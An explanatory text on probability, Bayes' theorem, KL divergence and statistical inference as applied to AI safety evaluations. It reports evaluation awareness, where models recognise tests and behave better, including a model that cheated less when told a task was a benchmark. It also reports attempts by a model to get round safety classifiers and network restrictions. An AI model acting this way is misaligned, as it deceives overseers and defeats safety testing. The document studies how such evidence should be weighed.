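# Probability, Bayes' theorem and statistical inference for AI safety research

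## The basic ideas of probability

Probability is the branch of mathematics that deals with chance. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to anything that may or may not happen, and it provides rules for calculating other probabilities from these. Statistical inference uses the same rules to reason from observed results back to the process that produced them. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat started the subject in seventeenth-century France, in letters about games of chance, and the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published its standard axioms in 1933.

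AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, needs both because much of its evidence is uncertain. Typical evidence comes from an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of the ten attempts. Judging how well ten attempts support an estimated success rate of 30% requires probability.

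Ten runs of one program on one task can end differently when the program uses a language model. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random from a list of weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature 0 the model should always take the top candidate. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools such as a command line, on a standard set of 500 software repair tasks. The score of an unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst pass through the tasks, and temperature 0 did not remove the spread. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server batches requests can change which token is picked when the top candidates have nearly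 equal weights.

A small difference in wording can decide whether an agent's run succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs at temperature 0 that agreed for 93 tokens and then phrased the next thought slightly differently. One run went on to search a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Tools also add randomness, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists plugin errors as a source alongside the model's sampling. Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

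### Events and the three axioms

Take two runs of a model on some task and write S for success and F for failure. There are four possible outcomes: SS, SF, FS and FF. An event is any set of outcomes. The event "at least one run succeeds", for example, consists of SS, SF and FS. A probability function P gives each event a number, subject to three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) states in roughly this form:

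1. P(A) is never negative.
2. The probability that one of the possible outcomes occurs is 1.
3. If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Suppose SS has probability 0.09, SF and FS have 0.21 each, and FF has 0.49. These add up to 1, as they must. The first run succeeds in SS and SF, so by the third axiom it succeeds with probability 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, and so does the second. The probability of at least one success is 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.51. Adding 0.30 and 0.30 would wrongly give 0.60, because it counts SS twice; the third axiom applies only to events that cannot happen together. A quicker way to find the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, because the event includes every outcome except FF.

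Kolmogorov also extended the third axiom to infinite sequences of events. Some theorists dispute this extension, but reasoning about a finite batch of test runs does not require it.

### Conditional probability and independence

Often part of the result is already in. Orloff and Bloom, in *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, notes for an introductory course at MIT, present conditional probability as the answer to how an event's probability changes with extra information. The probability of A given B is

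P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

The formula P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B) considers only the outcomes in which B happened and gives the share of their probability that belongs to A. Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives the product rule, P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B), which extends to any number of events.

AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps. If they had to be completed in strict order, the probability of finishing would be the product of 32 conditional probabilities, each being the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. A model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attempts, compared with 30% at 96.3% per step and about 72% at 99%. A modest gain in reliability per step can therefore look like a sudden leap if researchers record only whether the whole chain succeeded.

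Swapping the two events in a conditional probability can change its value. Every run that finishes such a chain has passed step 16, so P(passed step 16 | finished) is 1, but P(finished | passed step 16) may be far lower. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other.

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(A | B) = P(A). The product rule then becomes P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). The two runs above were independent because, given a success in the first, the second succeeds with probability 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, the same as before.

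Real test runs are often not independent, usually because they share a cause. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on the easy half of a test's tasks and 10% of the time on the hard half. If we pick a task at random and run the model on it twice, each run has a 0.5 probability of success. If the runs were independent, both would succeed with probability 0.25, but the actual probability is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41. The runs do not influence each other, but they share a task, so a success on the first is evidence that the task is easy. It raises the probability of success on the second to 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82.

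Measurements show the same pattern. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If every task had that success rate and the attempts were independent, the agent would solve about 88% of tasks (1 − 0.656⁵) at least once in five attempts, and about 0.5% (0.344⁵) all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. The agent could hardly ever do many of the tasks and did a fair number of others reliably, and multiplying the average rate by itself doesn't account for this variation.

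Ten runs of one prompt in fresh sessions are close to ten independent observations when estimating a model's success rate on that task, but much closer to one observation than to ten when estimating its success rate across tasks in general. Dependence also matters when combining safeguards. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. Monitors that rely on similar models may well miss the same actions, which would make that rate higher.

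### Expectation and variance

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the number of successes in ten runs or the number of steps an agent completes. Its expectation, or mean, is the sum of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A Bernoulli variable is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the probability of success is p, its expectation is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

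An average does not always resemble a typical result. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over its ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the variables are dependent. An exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.05 class 4 problems* (2022) illustrates this. If n people get up and sit down again in random order, each returns to his or her own seat with probability 1/n, so the expected number who do is n × 1/n = 1, even though one person's seat affects everyone else's. The average score on a set of questions is therefore a sound estimate of the mean even when the answers are correlated, but an estimate of its precision that ignores the correlation will be wrong.

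The precision of an estimate depends on its spread, which variance measures. The variance of X is the expected squared distance from its mean, Var(X) = E[(X − μ)²], where μ is the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A Bernoulli variable with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when success or failure is certain. Variances of independent variables add, but those of dependent variables may not. Slides from the University of Washington give two examples in which X is +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin and has variance 1. If Y is always the opposite of X, their sum is always 0 and has variance 0. If X is added to itself, the sum is +2 or −2 and has variance 4, whereas the sum of two independent tosses has variance 2.

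Counting repeated runs of one task as separate evidence is a milder version of adding X to itself. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) splits the variance of a test score into variance between questions and variance between a model's repeated answers to the same question. In the example with easy and hard tasks, each task's success rate is 0.4 above or below the mean of 0.5, so differences between tasks contribute 0.4² = 0.16 to the variance. Randomness between runs contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is 0.25, which equals p(1 − p) at p = 0.5.

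Running the model again on the same tasks shrinks only the 0.09. With 100 tasks and one run each, the average score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Five runs each reduce it to 4.2, and more runs can't bring it below 4. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, applies it to AI testing. Here ρ is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, so five runs per task give a design effect of 1 + 0.64 × 4 = 3.56, and the average of the 500 answers is about as precise as the average of 140 independent ones.

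### The binomial and normal distributions

A distribution lists the possible values of a random variable together with their probabilities. The binomial distribution describes the number of successes in n independent runs that all have the same success probability p:

P(exactly k successes) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. Suppose a model really does succeed 30% of the time. Any one particular arrangement of three successes and seven failures has probability 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ = 0.027 × 0.0824, or about 0.00222. The number of such arrangements is (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120. So the model gets exactly 3 out of 10 with probability 120 × 0.00222, which is about 0.27. The same calculation for the other counts gives the whole distribution:

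| Successes in ten runs | Probability at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.103 |
| 6 | 0.037 |
| 7 | 0.009 |
| 8 or more | 0.002 |

The most probable number of successes is three, but the model gets a different number almost three-quarters of the time. It succeeds at most once about 15% of the time, and five or more times about 15% of the time. The mean is np = 3 and the variance is np(1 − p) = 2.1, so the standard deviation is about 1.4 successes.

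Other success rates could also have produced 3 successes in 10 attempts. A model with p = 0.2 gets exactly 3 with probability 0.20, and one with p = 0.5 does so with probability 0.12. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview on the same attack, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. A model with p = 0.3 does at least that well about 5% of the time, which suggests a real improvement. But this calculation treats p = 0.3 as known, when it is also an estimate from only ten attempts, so the evidence for improvement is weaker than the 5% suggests.

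For large n the binomial is close to the normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve determined by its mean and standard deviation. A normal variable falls within one standard deviation of its mean 68% of the time, within two 95% of the time, and within three 99.7% of the time. On 100 independent questions with p = 0.5, the number of correct answers has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so it should be between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time. The exact binomial figure is 96.5%. Wang concludes that a model with 52 correct answers out of 100 is not reliably better than one with 50.

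### What large samples guarantee

The law of large numbers is one of two theorems that explain why it helps to collect more data. As the number of independent draws from one distribution with mean μ grows, the probability that their average lies within a fixed margin of μ approaches 1, however small the margin. *Central Limit Theorem and the Law of Large Numbers* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) works this out for a fair coin. The share of heads falls within 0.1 of one half with probability 0.66 after 10 tosses and 0.96 after 100. For a margin of 0.01, it takes about 10,000 tosses to reach a probability of about 0.96.

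The usual proof of the law of large numbers uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a variable with finite variance is far from its mean. The textbook chapter *Law of Large Numbers* applies it to trials with a success rate of 0.3 and shows that the average of n trials is off by 0.1 or more with probability at most 21/n. For ten trials the bound is 2.1, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. For 100 trials it is 0.21, while the exact probability is about 0.04. The bound is loose because it holds for every distribution with the same variance.

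By the central limit theorem, the average of n independent draws from the same distribution, with mean μ and finite variance σ², is approximately normal for large n, with mean μ and variance σ²/n. This holds even if the distribution of the individual draws is far from normal. The standard deviation of the average, σ/√n, is called the standard error, and most error bars are based on it. Because it shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as much data.

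If the runs are not independent, their average can converge to the wrong value. In the earlier example, the average over ten thousand runs of one easy task converges to 0.9, although the mean over all tasks is 0.5. Without a finite variance, the normal curve may never appear. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case that has no mean either, and Purdue University's lecture notes *Laws of large numbers* show that the average of any number of draws from it is as widely scattered as a single draw. The law of large numbers needs only a finite mean, as slides from the University of Washington point out, though the proof is harder without a finite variance. With too little data, the normal curve approximates the true distribution poorly. For a failure that occurs once in 100 runs on average, it gives about a 16% chance of fewer than zero failures in the next 100 runs.

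The variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p), which is always finite because it cannot exceed 0.25. The finite-variance condition may not hold for quantities with no upper limit, such as the damage from an accident, where one case can outweigh all the others combined.

Neither theorem corrects for measuring the wrong thing. Orloff and Bloom warn that averaging many readings from a faulty instrument gives a very accurate estimate of a wrong value. AISI's simulated network, for example, had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. A thousand more attempts would have given a very precise estimate of the model's success rate on that network, but would not have reduced the uncertainty about its success rate on a defended one.

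Everything so far follows from the axioms once some probabilities are given, but the axioms fix those starting probabilities only for certain and impossible events. The 30% in the binomial example, for instance, was an assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three concepts of probability: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is, and a physical feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Statisticians disagree along related lines about whether a probability is a degree of belief, a long-run frequency, or a number that is meaningful only when a tested model or record supports it.

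## Bayes' theorem and what a passed safety test shows

Bayes' theorem is the rule for working back from evidence to the probability of a hypothesis. It follows from the product rule in two lines, so people who disagree about what probability means all accept it. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman. His friend Richard Price published Bayes' essay on the problem in 1763, two years after Bayes died.

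### Deriving the theorem

Let H be a hypothesis, such as "this request is harmful", and let E be a piece of evidence, such as "the filter flagged this request". The product rule gives the probability that both are true in two ways:

P(H and E) = P(E) × P(H | E)

P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

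P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call it the likelihood when they hold the evidence fixed and compare hypotheses. The evidence can arise whether the hypothesis is true or false, so P(E) is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases, P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H).

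The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the two conditional probabilities with American death statistics for the year 2000. About 2.4 million people died that year, and 1.36 million of them were among the country's 16.6 million people aged 75 or over. Someone who died therefore had a 57% probability of being at least 75, but someone aged 75 or over had an 8.2% probability of dying. Reading P(E | H) as though it were P(H | E) is a common error. In one version, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, a prosecutor argues that because an innocent person would rarely match the evidence, a defendant who matches it is unlikely to be innocent.

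### Odds and log-odds

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Dividing the theorem for H by the theorem for "not H" cancels P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing, however striking it looks. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

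Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends the log-odds form mainly because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. With logarithms to base 10, adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by ten, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds 2 whatever the prior was. Going from 1% to 50% takes as much evidence as going from 50% to 99%, since both multiply the odds by 99.

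Schools of statistics disagree about which hypotheses can have a prior probability. People who define probability as long-run frequency accept a prior for "this request is harmful", because there are many requests and a definite share of them is harmful. They generally reject one for "this model is unsafe", because there is only one such model and it either is unsafe or isn't. People who define probability as degree of belief accept both priors, but they have to explain where the prior for the model comes from.

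### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose that a classifier, a program that sorts requests to an AI system into harmful and harmless, catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. One request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then divide up as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
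| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same answer faster. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105. In base-10 logarithms, we add the log likelihood ratio to the log prior odds to get the log posterior odds, −4.00 + 1.98 = −2.02.

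The 1 in 10,000 is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Someone who ignores it and looks only at the 95% will badly overestimate the probability that a flagged request is harmful. A flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of harm by 95, but those odds were very low to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the base-rate fallacy to confusing how much a piece of evidence adds with how much evidence there is in total.

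The table also shows that reducing false flags would raise the share of correct flags far more than catching more harmful requests would. Catching every harmful request would raise the share only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. Passing every flagged request to a second classifier with the same error rates would raise it to 47%, provided that the two classifiers' errors were independent. Even the original classifier may be good enough if a flag only triggers a closer look. If a flag blocks the request, the classifier turns away about 10,000 harmless requests in every million.

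Real base rates can be this low. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, monitoring of the model's internal use caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The true rate may be higher because this figure includes only what the monitoring caught.

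Tests of detectors often contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of programs meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector they tested themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random attack above a random harmless session about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct.

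Those figures give an alert from this detector a likelihood ratio of about 4. If half the sessions in a test set were attacks, about 80% of the detector's alerts would be right. The likelihood ratio also varies with the mix of harmless sessions, because some look more like attacks than others. Abbasi and colleagues found that changing only this mix moved the 7.6% to anywhere between 3.9% and 11.7%.

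### A clean test result

A company could estimate the base rate of harmful requests by having people label a random sample. Nobody can estimate the probability that a new model is unsafe this way, so the prior has to be a judgement. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% probability that a model is unsafe, meaning that it would sabotage its users' work given a good opportunity. A test offers it such an opportunity. A safe model passes with probability 0.98, and an unsafe one with probability 0.30.

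The model passes. The prior odds that it is unsafe are 0.25, and the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.98 = 0.306. The posterior odds are 0.0765, which is a probability of about 7%. If the model had failed, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.70 / 0.02 = 35, and the probability would have risen to about 90%.

Suppose instead that an unsafe model can recognise the test and behaves well during it, so that it passes with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio for a pass becomes 0.95 / 0.98 = 0.97, and the posterior is about 19.5%, almost the same as the prior. The transcript of the test could be identical in both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A pass that an unsafe model would very probably also have achieved does little to undermine the hypothesis that the model is unsafe.

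A different prior would change the posterior but not the likelihood ratio. In the first version of the test, a researcher who started at 50% would end at 23%, and one who started at 2% would end at 0.6%. They could still agree that a pass multiplies the odds by a bit under a third. An evaluator's estimate of the two pass probabilities is more useful than a verdict of "safe", because a reader can combine their ratio with any prior.

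### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Reports from 2025 already described it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of some runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% during training.

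Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to recognise tests when asked as an upper bound on its awareness of being tested, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. How often a model says it is being tested is a lower bound, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

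The two bounds can be far apart. When AISI tested Claude Opus 5 before its release, the model raised the possibility that it was being tested in about 10% of runs in one evaluation and 3% in another. When it was given pairs of real transcripts and synthetic copies, it could tell which was real 95% of the time. In a statement that Anthropic reproduces in full, AISI concludes that good performance may not represent behaviour in deployment. How often models voice awareness of a test also doesn't seem to follow how well they can detect one. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness much more than earlier models did. Opus 5 voiced it less than the models it was compared with, and Anthropic could not explain why.

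A model's ability to recognise a test matters to the calculation only if recognising it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic judged that recognising tests had modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on how they behave.

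*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single wording, which peralice picked as the most telling from earlier work. It therefore shows that such an effect can occur, but not how large it usually is.

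Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Researchers at OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar real cases. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models voiced awareness in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones, and scored 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test. They succeeded in 61% of the runs in which they correctly worked out what the test measured, and in 23% of those in which they assumed the opposite aim.

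In the worked example, that kind of confusion would lower the pass rate of safe models, which would make both a pass and a failure weaker evidence about the model. If a safe model passed only 60% of the time and an unsafe one still passed 30% of the time, a pass would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to 11%, and a failure would raise it only to 30%.

None of these rates can go straight into the calculation. The number it needs is the probability that an unsafe model both recognises the test and behaves better because of it, and the models that researchers have measured are mostly ones that nobody has shown to be unsafe. The best a researcher can do is to try several values:

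| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well | Its probability of passing | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability that the model is unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 7.1% |
| 10% | 0.365 | 0.37 | 8.5% |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.64 | 13.8% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 19.5% |

An evaluator who can't narrow down the first column has little to report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions one outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The useful measurement for developers is how awareness affects behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of audit transcripts scored high for awareness, up from 32% for Opus 5, and objects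 that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

### Five passes

Suppose the model passes five such tests. If the results are independent given the hypothesis, the likelihood ratios multiply to 0.306⁵ ≈ 0.0027, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 20% to 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,500.

Independence given the hypothesis means that once we know whether the model is safe, one result gives no further information about the next. The results may still be correlated for someone who doesn't know whether the model is safe, just as two runs on a task of unknown difficulty are. Here, the first pass raises the probability of a second pass from 84% to 93%. The calculation accounts for this correlation but not for correlation from any other shared cause.

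At the other extreme, an unsafe model's result on the first test might determine its results on the rest. Perhaps 30% of unsafe models would never take this kind of opportunity and the other 70% always would. An unsafe model then passes all five tests with probability 0.30, the same as for one test. If safe models' results repeat in the same way, five passes provide no more evidence than one, and the posterior stays at 7%. The same five passes therefore give a posterior of 7% or 0.07%, depending only on how dependent the tests are assumed to be.

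Evaluation awareness is a shared cause of this kind, and even a small chance of it matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognises all the tests and passes each with probability 0.95, and that otherwise it passes each with probability 0.30. It then passes all five with probability 0.1 × 0.95⁵ + 0.9 × 0.30⁵ = 0.080. The posterior is about 2.2%, roughly thirty times as high as if the tests were independent. Five more passes only bring it down to 1.8%, because almost all the remaining risk lies in the case where the model recognises tests, and more tests of the same kind can hardly reduce that risk. A test that the model couldn't distinguish from real work would reduce it much more.

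Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions in its automated audit of Opus 5, but they came from about 1,600 scenarios run twice each, and one model, Claude Mythos 5, judged the results. If that judge tends to miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, it may miss it in every session.

The researcher could also mistakenly count a single test twice. If her prior was 20% only because she had already read about a clean result, updating on that result again would lower it to 7% without any new evidence. This mistake is easy to make when a developer's report, a news story and an expert's opinion all rest on the same experiment.

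### Selected evidence

The likelihood must account for how the evidence reached the person judging it. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests and publishes one that the model passed. An unsafe model passes at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, and a safe one almost certainly does. The likelihood ratio for a published pass is therefore 0.83, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls only from 20% to 17%. A reader who thought the developer had run only the published test would put that probability at 7%.

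Selection can also make a safe model look dangerous. If a safe model fails 2% of the time, a tester who makes 200 independent attempts has a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure. A published failure is therefore weak evidence about the model unless the tester also reports the number of attempts. The share of attempts on which the model failed is much more informative, because an unsafe model would have failed on about 140 of the 200 and a safe one on about four.

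Anthropic's study of Opus 5's internal representations shows how selecting the data limits what a result can establish. The company used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into short English descriptions, and the top categories of findings included the model treating its task as something a grader would mark. Anthropic ran the tool on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, largely from an early version of the model. The findings are good evidence that such representations occur, but they can't show how often the representations occur in ordinary use.

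## Likelihood and KL divergence in how models are trained

A language model's parameters are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. Each setting of the parameters amounts to a hypothesis about how text continues, and training searches for a setting with a high likelihood, meaning one that gives the training text a high probability. Statisticians who disagree about priors all accept likelihood, so the mathematics of training doesn't depend on how we interpret probability.

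### Maximum likelihood

Suppose a model succeeds in 7 of 10 independent runs. If its true success rate is p, the binomial formula gives this result the probability 120 × p⁷ × (1 − p)³. That is 0.117 at p = 0.5, 0.267 at p = 0.7 and 0.057 at p = 0.9. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of p that makes the observed result most probable. The logarithm of the likelihood peaks at the same value and is easier to work with:

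log L(p) = log 120 + 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p)

The slope of the log-likelihood is 7/p − 3/(1 − p), which is zero when 7(1 − p) = 3p. This gives p = 0.7, the observed share of successes. With little data the estimate can be extreme. Ten successes in ten runs give an estimate of 1, which would mean the model could never fail.

By the product rule, the probability that a language model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the text has probability 0.09. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to −log 0.09 = 2.41, or 0.80 per token. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this average negative log-likelihood over the whole training text. This is the same as raising the likelihood, as *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026)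 sets out for a model that predicts particle collisions token by token. People can score probability forecasts with the same logarithmic penalty.

Suppose "yes" follows a question in 70% of the training text and "no" follows it in 30%. A model that gives "yes" the probability q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is 0.76 at q = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7, where q matches the frequency of "yes" in the text. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text, whether or not "yes" is the correct answer.

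### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Let P be the true distribution of the data and Q the model's distribution. Three quantities describe how well Q predicts data from P:

- Entropy: H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)
- Cross-entropy: H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)
- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x) / Q(x)] = H(P, Q) − H(P)

Cross-entropy is the model's average loss on data from P. Entropy is the lowest loss any model could reach, and KL divergence is the model's excess over that minimum. In the "yes" and "no" example, the entropy is 0.61. A model with q = 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.76, so its KL divergence from the data is 0.15. These values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

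Because text is partly unpredictable, even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, equal to the entropy of the text. Nobody knows the entropy of human text exactly, so the loss alone doesn't show how far a model is from that limit, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimates the entropy by fitting a curve to the losses of models of different sizes. The constant part of the curve is the estimate of the entropy, and the part that shrinks as models grow is the estimate of the KL divergence. This works only if the curve has the right form, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than such curves predict.

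### Why the direction matters

KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions changes it. Take P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1):

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

Each figure is an average log likelihood ratio. If a coin is fair, each toss adds 0.51 on average to the log odds that it is fair rather than biased 90 to 10. Ten tosses add 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 165. If the coin is biased, ten tosses add an average of 3.7 to the log odds that it is biased, which multiplies those odds by about 40. The first number is larger because a fair coin soon produces several results that would be rare for the biased one, while the biased coin mostly produces results that are common for both.

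When the target is the data and we are adjusting the model, KL(target‖model) is the forward KL and KL(model‖target) is the reverse KL. Forward KL weights errors by how often the target produces an output, and reverse KL weights them by how often the model does. *FlowCPO* (2026) notes that, under reverse KL, parts of the target that the model rarely visits contribute little. Consider two models that imperfectly imitate a target with two good answers:

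| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | | |
| Broad model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.46 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad model, which produces nonsense 30% of the time but covers both good answers. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow model, which almost never gives answer B. Ordinary training on text minimises forward KL, so it heavily penalises a model for giving a very low probability to anything in the text. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that the difference between forward and reverse KL matters when the model can't match the target exactly. A perfect match has zero divergence in both directions.

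Wide coverage doesn't guarantee a better model. *CRISP* (2026) describes a method for training a model on its own outputs to reason more briefly. The model solved 95.7% of a set of mathematics problems when trained with reverse KL, but 5.7% when trained with forward KL. Most of the forward-KL model's answers ran to nearly the maximum length.

### Learning from comparisons

A model that matched its training text perfectly would produce errors and abuse as often as they appear in that text. Developers therefore train models further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

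Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model of such choices in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

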